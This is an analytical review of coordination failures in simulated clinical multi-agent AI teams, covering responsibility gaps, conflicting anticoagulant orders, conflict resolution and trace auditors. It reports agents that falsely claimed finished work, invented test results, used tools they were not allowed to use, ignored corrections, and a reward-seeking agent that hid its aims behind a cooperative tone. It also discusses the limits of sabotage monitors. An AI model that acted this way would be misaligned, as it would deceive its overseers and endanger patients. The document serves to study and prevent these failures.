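During development, Paliskara and colleagues screened each scenario to ensure that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could reach 80% success. Otherwise, a team might fail for reasons unrelated to coordination, such as the model not knowing that metronidazole interacts with warfarin or the calendar having no workable solution. If one agent can do the task with the same tools and facts, a team's failure is more likely to come from the division of work.

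The screen also favours the coordinator because it excludes cases that are too much for one agent, where a team might be most useful. It didn't work perfectly either, since the same coordinator averaged only 59.6% on the scattered scenarios in the main experiment. The gaps in the table show how these models behave on selected, simulated cases, so they can't be used to estimate how many patients a real clinic would miss.

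### Tasks that no agent takes on

A responsibility gap is a task that several agents could do but none has to. The simulated clinic created one by accident when it retired any agent that gave five empty replies in a row, because no other agent had the job of covering for it. Retirements were frequent in GPT-5.6-terra's silent teams. In the scattered scenarios, 75 calls to retired agents went unanswered. They included callbacks from at least 63 of 1,045 urgent patients, and none of those 63 got an appointment in time.

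Larger teams may make such gaps more likely. In another of the researchers' experiments, 4 to 16 agents shared a computing budget that was too small for all their users' jobs, so someone had to decide which jobs mattered most. From the smallest teams to the largest, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. The larger teams also had different jobs, so size may not fully explain the drop. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams' scores at every size. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated customer service, where splitting the work between agents had no detectable effect on wrongful changes to records but led to more cases where agents failed to act.

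An agent with sole authority can still make mistakes if it acts before it has the facts. Paliskara and colleagues also tested personal assistants that shared a group booking or food order, in which one user had made a particular request. That request was sent to the agent placing the order in 94–99% of completed runs, but the agent received it before ordering in only 47–67%. The researchers then repeated failed runs. With Opus 5, 46% succeeded on a plain repeat, 47% when a lead agent had the sole right to place the order, and 73% when the order was blocked until the agent had read its messages. A hospital that made one agent responsible for prescribing would have the same problem if that agent could prescribe before reading its messages.

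### A simulated robot team in an emergency department

In *From MAS to MARS*, Bai, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied a team with one agent clearly in charge. Four simulated robots, each controlled by a language model, had to get a health worker to a patient in an emergency department. One robot guided the worker to the room, a second collected the worker's identity and specialty, and a third displayed the details of the care team. Each of these three had a tool that the others were not allowed to use. The fourth, the manager, assigned the tasks, checked the results and wrote a final report.

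In the first task, the researchers deliberately made the assigned worker unavailable. The guiding robot should report this, and the manager should find a replacement or call a human supervisor before the team moves on.

In the first study, the robots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in a software framework called CrewAI. The team did five runs without a knowledge base and five with one, which set out each robot's duties and tools, the signs of failure and the steps for recovery. The average score on seven criteria rose from 45% to 73%. The score for handling the reported problem was zero in both conditions. Across the ten runs, the researchers counted five kinds of failure:

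- a robot used a tool that belonged to another (10 runs)
- the manager failed to deal with a reported problem in time (10 runs)
- the manager did other robots' tasks or delegated its own (8 runs)
- a robot ignored the prescribed workflow (4 runs)
- the manager claimed to have finished work that it had not done (2 runs).

For the second study, Bai and colleagues switched to the AutoGen framework and changed how the robots communicated. The manager now had to respond after every task, and the other robots had to interpret their tools' output and report back. Over 20 runs with GPT-4o, the average score was 89%, and the score for handling problems rose from zero to 90%. In two runs, however, the manager delegated nothing and made up the entire workflow.

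The researchers then did 20 runs with o3, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. It called for human help in 13 runs, compared with 5 for GPT-4o, and its plans were much more detailed. In 11 runs, it also reached conclusions that the tools' output did not support, compared with 2 for GPT-4o. In nine runs, a robot ignored the manager's corrections, which never happened with GPT-4o.

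### Whether team structure is the main limit

*Before Humans Join the Team*, the revised version of the paper (April 2026), concludes from these results that team structure limits coordination more than knowledge or model capability does. The best evidence is the score for handling problems, which stayed at zero with detailed written instructions for recovery and rose to 90% only when the manager had to respond after each task.

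The overall scores give less support to the new structure. Adding the knowledge base raised the average by 28 points, and the new structure raised it by a further 16. The second increase also coincided with the switch from CrewAI to AutoGen, and Bai and colleagues accept that the framework may account for some of the change in behaviour. They report no runs of the new structure without the knowledge base, so its effect alone is unclear.

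The comparison with model capability is even weaker. The researchers tested o3 only in the new structure and sorted its behaviour into themes instead of scoring it, so it has no success rate to compare with GPT-4o's. Both models are also old (the GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and o3 from April 2025), and a newer model might have handled the problem even in the original structure. Because the experiment used one scenario and one planted problem, it supports a narrower conclusion, that written guidance did not get this team to deal with a reported failure and compulsory reporting probably did.

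*Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) varied the chain of command within one system for agents that control simulated bodies. Task-allocation failures rose from 8.4% under a hierarchy that human experts designed to 21.0% under one that a language model generated. This is a cleaner test of structure, though not a clinical one. In the clinic experiment, written instructions alone raised Opus 5's success by 25 points, with no change to the team's structure. Whether structure is the main limit seems to depend on the task and on how reliably the model follows instructions.

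### Whether the best components make the best system

Hospitals tend to buy AI tools one at a time. Choosing the best product for each step produces the best system only if the best choice for one step doesn't depend on what performs the others. The measure of quality must also reflect what the next agent needs.

Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this approach at Stanford with 2,400 real cases from MIMIC-CDM, a set of anonymized records from a Boston hospital. All the patients had come to the emergency department with abdominal pain, and each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall. The researchers divided diagnosis into three stages:

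1. A gathering agent requests examinations, laboratory tests and scans.
2. An interpretation agent labels each laboratory value as high, normal or low.
3. A diagnosis agent ranks the possible diseases.

The researchers set aside 20 cases for preparation and used half of the rest to find the best of eight models for each stage. GPT-4o performed best at gathering, GPT-4.1 at interpretation and Gemini 2.0 Flash at diagnosis. The researchers then tested eight single-agent and 26 multi-agent systems, including the one that combined these three models, on the remaining 1,190 cases.

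| System | Correct diagnosis | Invented test results | Gathered too little information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best component for each stage | 67.7% | 13.9% | 7.1% |
| Most accurate multi-agent system | 77.4% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Most accurate single agent | 75.6% | not reported | not reported |

Multi-agent systems as a group had little advantage over single agents in diagnosis. Across all pairings of a multi-agent system with a single agent, the multi-agent system interpreted laboratory values better in 87.5% but diagnosed better in only 52.9%. Only two of the other 25 multi-agent systems were less accurate than the one built from the best components.

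Bedi and colleagues trace the system's failures to the division of information gathering and diagnosis between separate agents. The gathering agent could order scans, but it sometimes stopped before it had essential information, particularly scans for patients with pancreatitis, because it did not recognize that the case needed them. The diagnosis agent then tried to order the missing tests, which it had no authority to do, and made up the results.

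This account is persuasive but incomplete. The system invented results in 165 cases, but the researchers judged that it had gathered too little information in only 84, so at least 81 of the inventions must have another cause. Bedi and colleagues also suggest that models from different developers communicate in incompatible ways. That is harder to accept, because the most accurate system used two of the same models in different roles, with Gemini 2.0 Flash gathering and interpreting information and GPT-4o making the diagnosis. Systems with three different models had a median accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 74–75% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

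The choice of gathering agent may explain more. GPT-4o ranked first at that stage because it covered the most guideline-recommended types of test per test ordered, a measure that rewards ordering few tests. Across all the systems, this measure had almost no correlation with diagnostic accuracy (−0.06). The top-ranked gathering agent was therefore the most efficient at ordering tests, but it may not have given the diagnosis agent what it needed. A hospital that compares products by their published scores could easily make the same mistake.

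The 10-point gap in accuracy is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the most accurate of the other 25 systems after seeing the test results. The gap is about 7 points against a typical system. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may invent results less often. But a better model in the same position would still have no legitimate way to obtain a missing scan. Bedi and colleagues did not test the obvious remedy of letting the diagnosis agent send a request back to the gathering agent.

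## Conflicting and duplicated recommendations

Two agents can make conflicting decisions even when both have the facts and the authority to treat the patient. These conflicts fall into four types.

| Type of conflict | Example |
|---|---|
| Incompatible facts | One agent reports normal kidney function, and another reports that it fell sharply this morning |
| Incompatible actions | One agent discharges the patient today, and another books a scan on the ward for tomorrow |
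| Different goals | One agent tries to free beds, and another tries to keep the patient until he can climb stairs |
| Harmful combination | Two agents each order a drug that is safe alone, and together the drugs cause bleeding |

Comparing the two statements about kidney function reveals the conflict between them, and a shared calendar would show that the discharge conflicts with the scan. Agents with different goals may disagree even when they have the same facts about the patient, so more evidence won't necessarily resolve the disagreement. Harmful combinations are the easiest to miss because the orders don't contradict each other, and detecting them requires knowing how the two drugs interact.

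Disagreement between agents is often useful. Suppose one agent recommends an anticoagulant, a drug that slows blood clotting, because the patient is at risk of a stroke. Another advises against it because he bled from a stomach ulcer last month. Both reasons are valid, and a doctor who sees the disagreement can tell that the decision is close. The disagreement becomes a coordination error if nobody notices it, or if a person or program settles it without good reason, for instance by keeping whichever answer came last.

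*Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026) sets up a test for incompatible facts. Several agents hold private information about a patient, and one agent's information is misleading. A summarizing agent reads all of it, names the misleading agent and gives a short reason. Another agent then has to work out the facts of the case from the agents' opinions and from shared information that may also be unreliable. The first task is easier than it would be in a hospital because the instructions state that a conflict exists and that one agent is the source. On a ward, the summarizing agent would first have to discover the conflict, and more than one agent might be wrong.

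### Two anticoagulants for one patient

Suppose a 70-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke, comes to hospital with a new clot in a leg vein. A cardiology agent orders apixaban, 5 mg twice a day, to prevent a stroke. A thrombosis agent orders rivaroxaban, 15 mg twice a day, to treat the clot. Both drugs are anticoagulants, and each dose is standard for its purpose. Either drug can serve both purposes, so she needs only one, and taking both could cause serious bleeding.

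Whether software notices the problem depends on what it compares.

| Check | Result for apixaban and rivaroxaban |
|---|---|
| Same drug | Misses the problem, because the names differ |
| Same class of drug | Catches it, because both drugs block the same clotting protein |
| Same purpose | Misses it, because one order is for stroke prevention and the other for a clot |
| Known interactions | Catches it, if the list of interactions includes this pair |

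If the thrombosis agent had ordered enoxaparin, an injected anticoagulant that works differently, a check on narrow drug classes would have missed the duplication. A check on all anticoagulants would catch it, but would also flag combinations that doctors intend. For example, doctors often start warfarin alongside heparin injections because warfarin takes several days to work, so software can't simply block every pair of anticoagulants.

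*PRISMATIC* (Ling, Lu and Chen, 2026) describes a system that builds such checks into a team of six agents. The agents share a blackboard, a file that all of them can read and add to. One agent organizes the patient's notes and another drafts a prescription. A safety agent looks for interactions between drugs, conflicts with the patient's conditions or allergies, and unsuitable doses. A fourth agent checks that the prescription covers every complaint without duplication. An evaluation agent combines the criticisms and either accepts the draft or sends it back, and the last agent compares finished prescriptions with what doctors prescribed. In the paper's example, a 67-year-old man who takes warfarin has muscle pain. A draft adds ibuprofen, the system detects the interaction with warfarin, and the final prescription has paracetamol instead.

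PRISMATIC defines duplication as two drugs for the same complaint. Apixaban and rivaroxaban would not count as duplicates under that definition, because the woman takes them for different reasons, so only the interaction check could catch them. The definition would also penalize two blood pressure drugs that a doctor had combined on purpose.

Ling and colleagues report that their system produced significantly fewer drug conflicts than single models did on hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database. They measure safety as the share of prescriptions with no known interaction. A system can improve that score by prescribing fewer drugs, so the score means little without their other measure, the share of the doctors' drugs that the system also chose. The design also depends on a shared blackboard, and two products from different companies may not even share a list of orders.

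### When timing defeats the checks

The right check on a shared list can still fail if two agents use the list at almost the same time:

1. At 10:00:00, the cardiology agent reads the order list and finds no anticoagulant.
2. At 10:00:02, the thrombosis agent reads the list and also finds none.
3. At 10:00:05, the cardiology agent orders apixaban.
4. At 10:00:06, the thrombosis agent orders rivaroxaban.

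Both agents checked and got a correct answer that was out of date seconds later, a problem programmers call a race condition. The usual remedy is to run the check when an order enters the list and let in only one order at a time, so the check on rivaroxaban would find the apixaban.

Clinicians also duplicate each other's orders. In *Factors contributing to an increase in duplicate medication order errors after CPOE implementation*, Wetterneck, Walker and colleagues (2011) reported 48 duplicate-order errors in intensive care before a move to electronic ordering and 167 after it. Some arose when two clinicians on the same ward round placed orders within minutes of each other, and others around shift changes. The software's duplicate alerts missed some true duplicates and raised many false alarms.

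Accepting orders one at a time doesn't prevent conflicts if the list they are checked against is incomplete. The list may omit a draft order awaiting a doctor's signature, or a single dose that the emergency department gave before the patient reached the ward. A drug can also keep working after its order has ended. If the cardiology agent cancels apixaban at noon, the list no longer shows it a minute later, but the drug is still in the patient's blood. The check therefore needs to cover drafts and recent doses as well as active orders.

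### Recommendations that appear only in a group

In the anticoagulant case, each dangerous element comes from an identifiable agent. In a 2026 preprint on the Authorea server, the AI researcher Aman Sharma claims that groups of agents also produce dangerous advice that none of them gives alone, and calls this effect "Emergent Misinformation Genesis". The Pioneer reports the results in *AI teams in hospitals may turn risky, says study*.

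The experiment had nearly 4,800 trials and about 97,000 AI interactions. It used models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and an open-weights research model. According to a companion document by Sharma, it covered ten clinical domains and three ways of connecting the agents. In 30–56% of cases, agents working together made clinical recommendations that were absent from their individual outputs. AI evaluators rated 70–87% of these additions as clinically dangerous. The study also documented 74 critical drug interactions, including duplicate prescriptions of blood thinners and painkillers.

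AI models judged the danger, so the study doesn't establish that doctors would agree or that patients would be harmed. Such judgements can depend heavily on the instructions, as Fox and colleagues found when they re-reviewed errors in the AI scribes' notes. The 74 drug interactions are easier to check, because a pharmacist can look each one up. If each occurred in a separate trial, they affected about 1.5% of trials, far fewer than a reader might infer from the evaluators' percentages.

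It is also hard to know how much of the new advice comes from interaction between agents. A language model can give different advice each time it reads the same case, so 20 calls give it many chances to produce new advice even without interaction. The fairest comparison would be with a single agent that answered the same case the same number of times without seeing other agents' output.

By contrast, PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports that, in a Stanford benchmark, multi-agent systems reduced harm on cases in which primary care doctors had sought a specialist's advice. Physicians had rated the benchmark's possible recommendations, so it is better evidence about harm than ratings by AI models. Both findings can be true, because a group of agents may remove more bad advice than it adds.

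Telling the agents to be careful may not solve the problem. In a separate study, Sharma gave agents four sets of safety instructions and measured how much new misinformation they produced on 400 invented cases and 400 real intensive care summaries. Instructions derived from the World Health Organization's AI ethics guidance cut the rate by 48% for GPT-4o-mini on the invented cases, but the same instructions raised it by 32.4% on real summaries from one database and by 41.6% on those from another. None of the four sets significantly reduced the rate in any of the six comparisons on real data. Sharma wrote one of the sets and disclosed this as a competing interest. The measure again depends on AI models, but the reversal is a good reason to distrust safety instructions tested only on invented cases.

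### Agents with different goals

A hospital gives its agents different goals whenever it assesses them by different measures, such as free beds for one and readmissions for another. Hung and colleagues made the differences explicit in a simulation of a mass-casualty emergency, in which agents had to decide whom to treat first. They gave four agents, all running on GPT-4o, different ethical outlooks:

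- a utilitarian, concerned with the best overall outcome
- a deontologist, concerned with duties and rules
- a libertarian, concerned with individual liberty
- a reward-seeker, concerned with its own reward.

The agents deliberated for five rounds and were prompted to justify their views, reflect on them and seek consensus. At first they kept to their assigned outlooks. In later rounds their values drifted, they shifted position strategically, and the group became unstable. The reward-seeking agent sounded cooperative but kept giving answers that served its reward, and it justified them inconsistently.

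The last result is the most relevant to hospitals, because anyone who judged that agent by its tone would have missed the conflict. The agent's reward-seeking is less surprising, since the researchers had told it to seek reward. They ran every session by hand, with one model and one type of emergency, so the simulation shows that such drift can happen but provides little evidence of how often. A single agent that reconsidered its answer five times might also drift.

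Other work supports the view that tests of single agents don't predict a group's choices. *MAEBE* (2025) found that the moral choices agents made in groups did not follow directly from those they made alone, and that peer pressure affected the groups' choices even when a supervising agent guided the discussion. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that teams of agents found more effective but less ethical solutions than single agents did. A hospital that measured only effectiveness would rate the teams as better and miss the ethical problem.

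### Interference without messages

Two systems that never exchange messages can also interfere with each other, because both act on the same patient. Suppose a system that predicts kidney injury flags a patient, the staff stop a harmful drug, and his kidneys recover. His record now shows worrying test results followed by a good outcome. A second system trained on many such records may learn to treat those results as harmless, because the records, though accurate, no longer show what happens to untreated patients.

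Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, before hospitals had begun to consider groups of agents. They used records of 130,000 critical care admissions at health systems in New York and Boston. One model predicted death and another predicted acute kidney injury. The researchers held each model's sensitivity at 90%, so it flagged nine in ten patients who had the outcome, and then measured its specificity, the share of the remaining patients it correctly left unflagged.

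| What the hospital does | Simulated effect |
|---|---|
| Uses the death model, then retrains it once on the resulting records | Its specificity falls by 9–39% |
| Builds the death model after the kidney model is already in use | Its specificity falls by 8–15% |
| Uses both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1–28% |

The ranges are wide because the damage depends on how often staff act on a prediction and how well the treatment works. A hospital seldom knows either in advance. These were simple predictive models that only gave warnings. Agents that place orders themselves could change the record faster, but nobody has shown this with the same method.

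A hospital that watches for a drop in accuracy can still miss interference. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, explains why. If doctors withhold intensive treatment from patients who a model predicts will die, more of those patients will die, and the model will look accurate.

Automatic infusion controllers can interfere with each other within minutes. Each controller measures something about the patient and adjusts a drug or fluid in response. Suppose a patient who has lost blood is connected to two controllers, one giving fluid and the other giving propofol, a sedative. Propofol lowers blood pressure, so the fluid controller responds as if the patient were still bleeding and gives more fluid. The extra fluid dilutes the propofol and the patient becomes less sedated, so the sedation controller raises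 the dose and blood pressure falls again. Yin, Tivay and colleagues (2022) examined this pair in *Conflicting Interactions in Multiple Closed-Loop Controlled Critical Care Treatments*, using mathematical models of the patient.

Testing each controller alone leaves out the other's response, so it can't show whether the two together will amplify a disturbance. Suppose, as a simplified example, that every 10% rise in propofol leads the fluid controller to give 8% more fluid, and every 10% rise in fluid leads the sedation controller to give 8% more propofol. Each full cycle then shrinks a disturbance to 64% of its previous size (0.8 × 0.8), and it soon disappears. If both responses are 12% instead, each cycle multiplies the disturbance by 1.44, and it grows until a dose limit or a person stops it.

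Independent controllers don't always clash. In *Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery*, Joosten and colleagues (2020) randomized 90 older surgical patients to manual care or to three separate controllers, one each for anaesthesia, fluids and ventilation. The controller group had slightly better cognitive scores a week later. This is encouraging, but the trial was probably too small to reveal a rare but dangerous interaction, and anaesthetists were present to intervene.

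### Ways to settle a conflict

The simplest rule is a fixed priority, in which one agent's order always overrides another's. If the thrombosis agent has priority, the woman with two anticoagulant orders takes rivaroxaban, the right treatment for her clot. But the drug may stop a few months later, when that course ends, although her heartbeat still puts her at risk of a stroke. If the cardiology agent has priority, she starts apixaban at 5 mg, although the normal dose for a new clot is 10 mg twice a day for the first week. Neither agent ordered the better plan, which would be a week of apixaban at the higher dose and then the lower dose long term. Fixed priority is safer for firm limits, such as a rule that a confirmed severe allergy overrides any order for that drug.

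PRISMATIC uses a more flexible kind of priority. Its evaluation agent gives a weight to each of six criteria, and the weights change as the system compares its prescriptions with the doctors'. If *r*ᵢ is a running average of recent errors on criterion *i*, the system first calculates that criterion's share of the trouble:

*u*ᵢ = exp(β*r*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β*r*ⱼ)

The new weight is then (1 − η)*W*ᵢ + η*u*ᵢ, where *W*ᵢ is the old weight, β controls how strongly the system favours the worst criterion, and η controls how fast the weights change. Suppose all six weights start at 16.7%, drug interactions have an average error of 1, and the other criteria have none. With β = 2 and η = 0.1, the weight on interactions rises to 21%. If the evaluation agent takes a weighted average, a prescription with a dangerous interaction and full marks elsewhere would still score 79%. A dangerous interaction should stop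 a prescription regardless of its other scores.

Voting is a poor fit for the anticoagulant case because there are only two agents and neither is wrong about its own condition. It can also create new conflicts if agents vote on each drug separately. For example, one agent might propose an anticoagulant alone, a second aspirin alone, and a third both drugs plus another to protect the stomach. The anticoagulant and aspirin each get two votes out of three and the stomach drug gets one, so the patient receives the riskier pair without the protection, which no agent recommended. Sanchez, Hitaj and colleagues (2025) study medication advice from short case descriptions. They start from the premise that simply pooling models often gives unstable recommendations, so they try to choose models that work well together.

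Evidence review means going back to the patient's documents to see which agent is right. It is the best way to resolve conflicting factual claims, because a laboratory result can show which statement about the patient's kidneys is current. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* advises clinicians to compare each agent's stated findings with the original case material before considering its conclusions. A reviewer who reads only the agents' summaries may repeat their mistakes, and checking the original documents won't help if they are wrong. Evidence review also can't settle whether to free a bed or give the patient longer to recover, because that choice depends on what the hospital and the patient value.

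Those choices should go to a clinician, but this has its own problems. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 articles, includes the concern that agreement among agents encourages clinicians to defer to them. The review lists proposed safeguards, including compulsory ways to override the system or record dissent, and human approval for critical tasks while routine ones run automatically. A clinician can't settle a conflict that the final summary has hidden, and a clinician who receives dozens of trivial conflicts a day may start to approve them without reading them.

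The referral therefore has to include both orders with their reasons and go to a named person. Otherwise, the cardiologist and the thrombosis specialist may each assume that the other will answer. The system also needs a safe default while it waits. If it holds both orders, the woman's clot goes untreated. One anticoagulant at the full dose for a new clot is probably safer for her than both drugs or neither.

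## Detecting coordination errors while agents work

A clinician can settle a conflict between two agents only if the system detects it before anyone acts on the orders. Some detectors apply fixed rules to orders and messages. Others look for warning signs in the agents' behaviour, such as disagreement. A third kind uses an auditor, an AI model that reads the trace and marks coordination errors without taking part in the clinical task. The information each kind uses largely determines which errors it can find.

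| Detector | Information it uses | Error it can catch | Error it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Orders, patient record, schedule | An order in the wrong patient's record | A valid code for the wrong test |
| Agents' signals | Answers, changes of answer, stated confidence | Two agents read the same scan differently | Three agents make the same mistake |
| Auditor | Messages, and often the original case | A summary drops a correct minority finding | A mistake inside a product that shares only its final output |

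### Fixed rules

Rule-based checks work well for errors that a programmer can define exactly, such as a mismatched patient number, an implausible unit or a duplicate order. They are fast and give the same answer every time. But Ghafouri's rule-based checker, which caught every wrong-patient error, missed every error in which the code was valid but referred to the wrong item.

Missing tests are harder to catch, because the software needs information showing that a test is due. A rule could easily enforce the standing instruction to test Dennis Ashfold's INR, but only once someone had entered his new antibiotic in the record. If his daughter's remark stays in the transcript of her call, the rule will not trigger.

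*TraceFix* (2026) applies rules to how agents work together instead of to their orders. Before the agents start, software searches a plan of locks and message channels for sequences of events that would break it, and repairs the plan if it finds one. While the agents work, a monitor rejects any coordination step outside the verified plan. This could prevent two agents from changing an order list at the same moment, but the monitor does not check whether an order is right for the patient. According to the paper, simply adding locks tends to change the type of failure instead of removing it.

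### Warning signs in the agents' behaviour

Disagreement and changed answers are easy to monitor because the system already has the agents' answers. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* advises clinicians to trust a result less if the agents reached it for incompatible reasons, or if it changed between rounds without new information. One panel of agents in the paper had to say whether a study had found a "July effect", a rise in complications from cancer surgery when new doctors start work. The correct answer was "no", but the lead agent answered "yes" in the first round and "maybe" in the second, on the same evidence.

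Some errors show up as disagreement between agents. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the doctor agent disagreed more often with the specialist after it had received a wrong suggestion. But agreement is much weaker evidence that no error has occurred. In another case from the audit, about an enlarged spleen and cirrhosis, three specialist agents gave the same wrong answer with the same justification, so there was no disagreement to detect.

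Stated uncertainty is probably the least reliable signal, because an agent that loses information can also lose the uncertainty attached to it. The AI scribe that recorded an inaudible answer as a definite aspirin allergy gave the doctor no sign that the entry was uncertain.

### Auditors that read the trace

An auditor can compare what agents wrote with the original case, so it can find errors that break no rule and cause no disagreement. The errors it can find still depend on what information it can access. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) tests whether a monitor needs information about both the agents' interactions and the state of their tasks to detect unsound work and bad assignments. In the simulated clinic, for example, a monitor that read only the messages might not notice that nobody was responsible for the waiting list.

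Hospitals that buy products from several companies may not be able to give an auditor enough access. *BRIDGE* (2026), which repairs faulty handoffs, assumes that failures leave evidence in shared messages and execution records. According to its paper, the method is less suitable when a failure happens entirely inside an opaque process. For example, an automated triage line that sends only "routine appointment" gives an auditor almost nothing to examine.

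Each check also requires another call to a model. *BRA-Audit* (2026) notes that checking agents at every round catches errors earlier but uses much of the computing on harmless exchanges. Its method therefore maps how information flows between agents and devotes a limited computing budget to the most critical points. In a hospital, these would probably include the last step before an order takes effect.

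Results from other fields are a reason for caution about monitoring. *AgentForesight* (2026), which trains an auditor to predict failures early, cites SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which AI monitors looked for deliberate sabotage by agents. The best monitor reached an AUC of 0.87, meaning it would rate a sabotaged run as more suspicious than an honest one 87% of the time. Coordination errors may be easier to detect because they are not deliberate, but this result is still well short of what a safety-critical system would need.

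### How MedAgentAudit's auditor works

MedAgentAudit attached an auditor to six medical multi-agent frameworks. The auditor ran on Google's Gemini-3-Flash and made its checks, called probes, at fixed steps. In one framework, ColaCare, several doctor agents analyse a case, a lead agent combines their views, the doctor agents review the result, and a final agent decides. The audit follows the same sequence:

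1. When ColaCare assigns specialties, the auditor checks whether they suit the clinical question.
2. After each doctor agent's analysis, the auditor compares it with the original text or image. It looks for invented findings and for images that the agent ignored.
3. During discussion and review, the auditor looks for repeated opinions, unresolved conflicts and a lack of specialist reasoning.
4. When the lead agent or the final agent combines the opinions, the auditor checks whether it dropped a correct minority view, relied on an agent's title instead of the evidence, or overlooked incompatible reasons. From the second round, it also looks for unexplained changes of mind.

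Each probe covers one type of failure. For invented findings, the auditor receives only the original case and the agent's latest output. For failures in discussion, it receives the messages up to that step. Its instructions define the failure and describe what does and does not count as one. The auditor returns a written reason and a score of 1 for a failure or 0 for none.

The agents never receive the auditor's results, so the auditor cannot influence the diagnosis. In one case, a radiology agent correctly reported that the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, were enlarged. Cardiology and internal medicine agents called them normal. The lead agent acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant but followed the majority. The auditor flagged this decision, but the panel's final answer was still wrong.

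This separation is useful for research because the audit measures the panel without changing it. A hospital would want a flag to hold an order or alert someone, but the study did not test whether that would improve diagnoses.

To say that the panel in the ventricle case dropped a correct minority view, the auditor must judge which view is correct, and the researchers do not list the answer among its inputs. Some of the audited panels ran on Gemini-3-Flash, the same model as the auditor. If that model misreads a scan, the panel and the auditor may well make the same mistake.

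### How experts checked the auditor

For each of the ten failure modes, the researchers randomly chose 20 steps that the auditor had flagged and 20 that it had not, for a total of 400. Three clinical experts from a group of six judged each step without knowing whether the auditor had flagged it, and the majority view became the reference.

| | Experts found the failure | Experts did not |
|---|---|---|
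| Auditor flagged the step | 152 | 48 |
| Auditor did not flag it | 6 | 194 |

The study summarizes the results with four measures, each averaged over the ten failure modes:

- **Sensitivity, or recall (0.965):** the share of the failures found by the experts that the auditor also flagged.
- **Specificity (0.808):** the share of steps without the failure that the auditor left unflagged.
- **F1 (0.845):** a combination of recall and precision, the share of flags that are right. It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.
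- **Fleiss' kappa (0.631):** the agreement among the three experts beyond chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) .

The auditor's accuracy varied widely between types of failure. For unsuitable specialties, 19 of its 20 flags were right, but for missing specialist knowledge only 12 were. The experts agreed least about the failures most closely related to false agreement. Their kappa was 0.50 for suppressed minority views, 0.48 for reliance on authority and 0.41 for overlooked contradictions. The auditor's scores on these failures are therefore less certain, because they are measured against the experts' judgments.

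The experts also knew the correct answer to each clinical question, which could help them recognize mistakes but may have made them more willing to find fault with a discussion that reached a wrong answer. Their instructions did warn them that a faulty discussion can still produce a correct answer. For the same reason, a flag from this auditor does not mean the diagnosis is wrong.

### Why the auditor would miss more in practice

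The high sensitivity depends on how the researchers chose the sample. According to the study's methods section, they used the auditor's own verdicts to select equal numbers of flagged and unflagged steps. In use, unflagged steps may be far more numerous, so the auditor could miss a larger share of failures than it did in the sample.

In the sample, 76% of flags were correct (152 of 200), and 3% of unflagged steps contained a failure (6 of 200). As an illustration, suppose the auditor checks 1,000 steps and flags 50. About 38 of the flags would be correct, and the auditor would miss about 28 failures among the other 950 steps. It would have found 38 of roughly 66 failures, a recall of about 57%. The study does not report this estimate, which is calculated here from its published counts.

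More generally, if the auditor flags a share *f* of all steps:

recall = 0.76*f* ÷ (0.76*f* + 0.03(1 − *f*))

When *f*, the share of steps flagged, is 50%, as in the sample, recall is 96%. Recall falls to 86% when *f* is 20% and to 20% when *f* is 1%. Specificity rises as *f* falls. If *f* were 5%, 12 of the 50 flags per 1,000 steps would be false, and specificity would be almost 99%.

The 57% recall estimate is very uncertain because it rests on six missed failures. A 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged steps with a failure is about 1.4% to 6.4%, which would put recall between 38% and 74%. The estimate also pools ten failure modes that differ greatly in frequency. The auditor flagged repeated opinions in 87% of its checks, and at that rate it would miss very few of them. It flagged overlooked contradictions in only 3.4% of checks in the first round of synthesis. The counts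 for that failure mode suggest a recall of about 37%, but this figure depends on a single miss.

A flag is still useful, since about three in four are correct. The absence of a flag is much less informative. In the example, about 6.6% of all steps contain a failure, and 3% of unflagged steps still do.

### Referring a case to a clinician

Some problems don't need a clinician. If an agent has unread messages, the system can make it read them before it orders anything, which improved results in the group-order experiment by Paliskara and colleagues. The agent may also be able to fill a gap by asking the sending agent a clarifying question. A clinician should decide when the evidence conflicts, when the choice depends on the patient's preferences, or when a mistake could cause serious harm.

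*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* recommends that clinicians be able to see the evidence, the votes, the dissenting reasons, any changes between rounds and any unresolved contradictions, in a form that allows a quick decision. For the woman with atrial fibrillation and a new leg clot, an alert might contain:

- **Problem:** apixaban and rivaroxaban are both on order, and both block the same clotting protein
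- **Evidence:** cardiology note on atrial fibrillation, today's scan of the leg, with links to both
- **Current status:** rivaroxaban will go ahead at the dose for a new clot, and apixaban is on hold
- **Decision needed:** one long-term anticoagulant plan, from a named doctor, before the next dose.

Few researchers have tested such displays with the people who would use them. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* cites a review of 69 studies on explaining AI results in cancer care, 83% of which did not involve clinicians. The paper adds that even an accurate explanation can be useless or confusing if it does not fit how clinicians make decisions.

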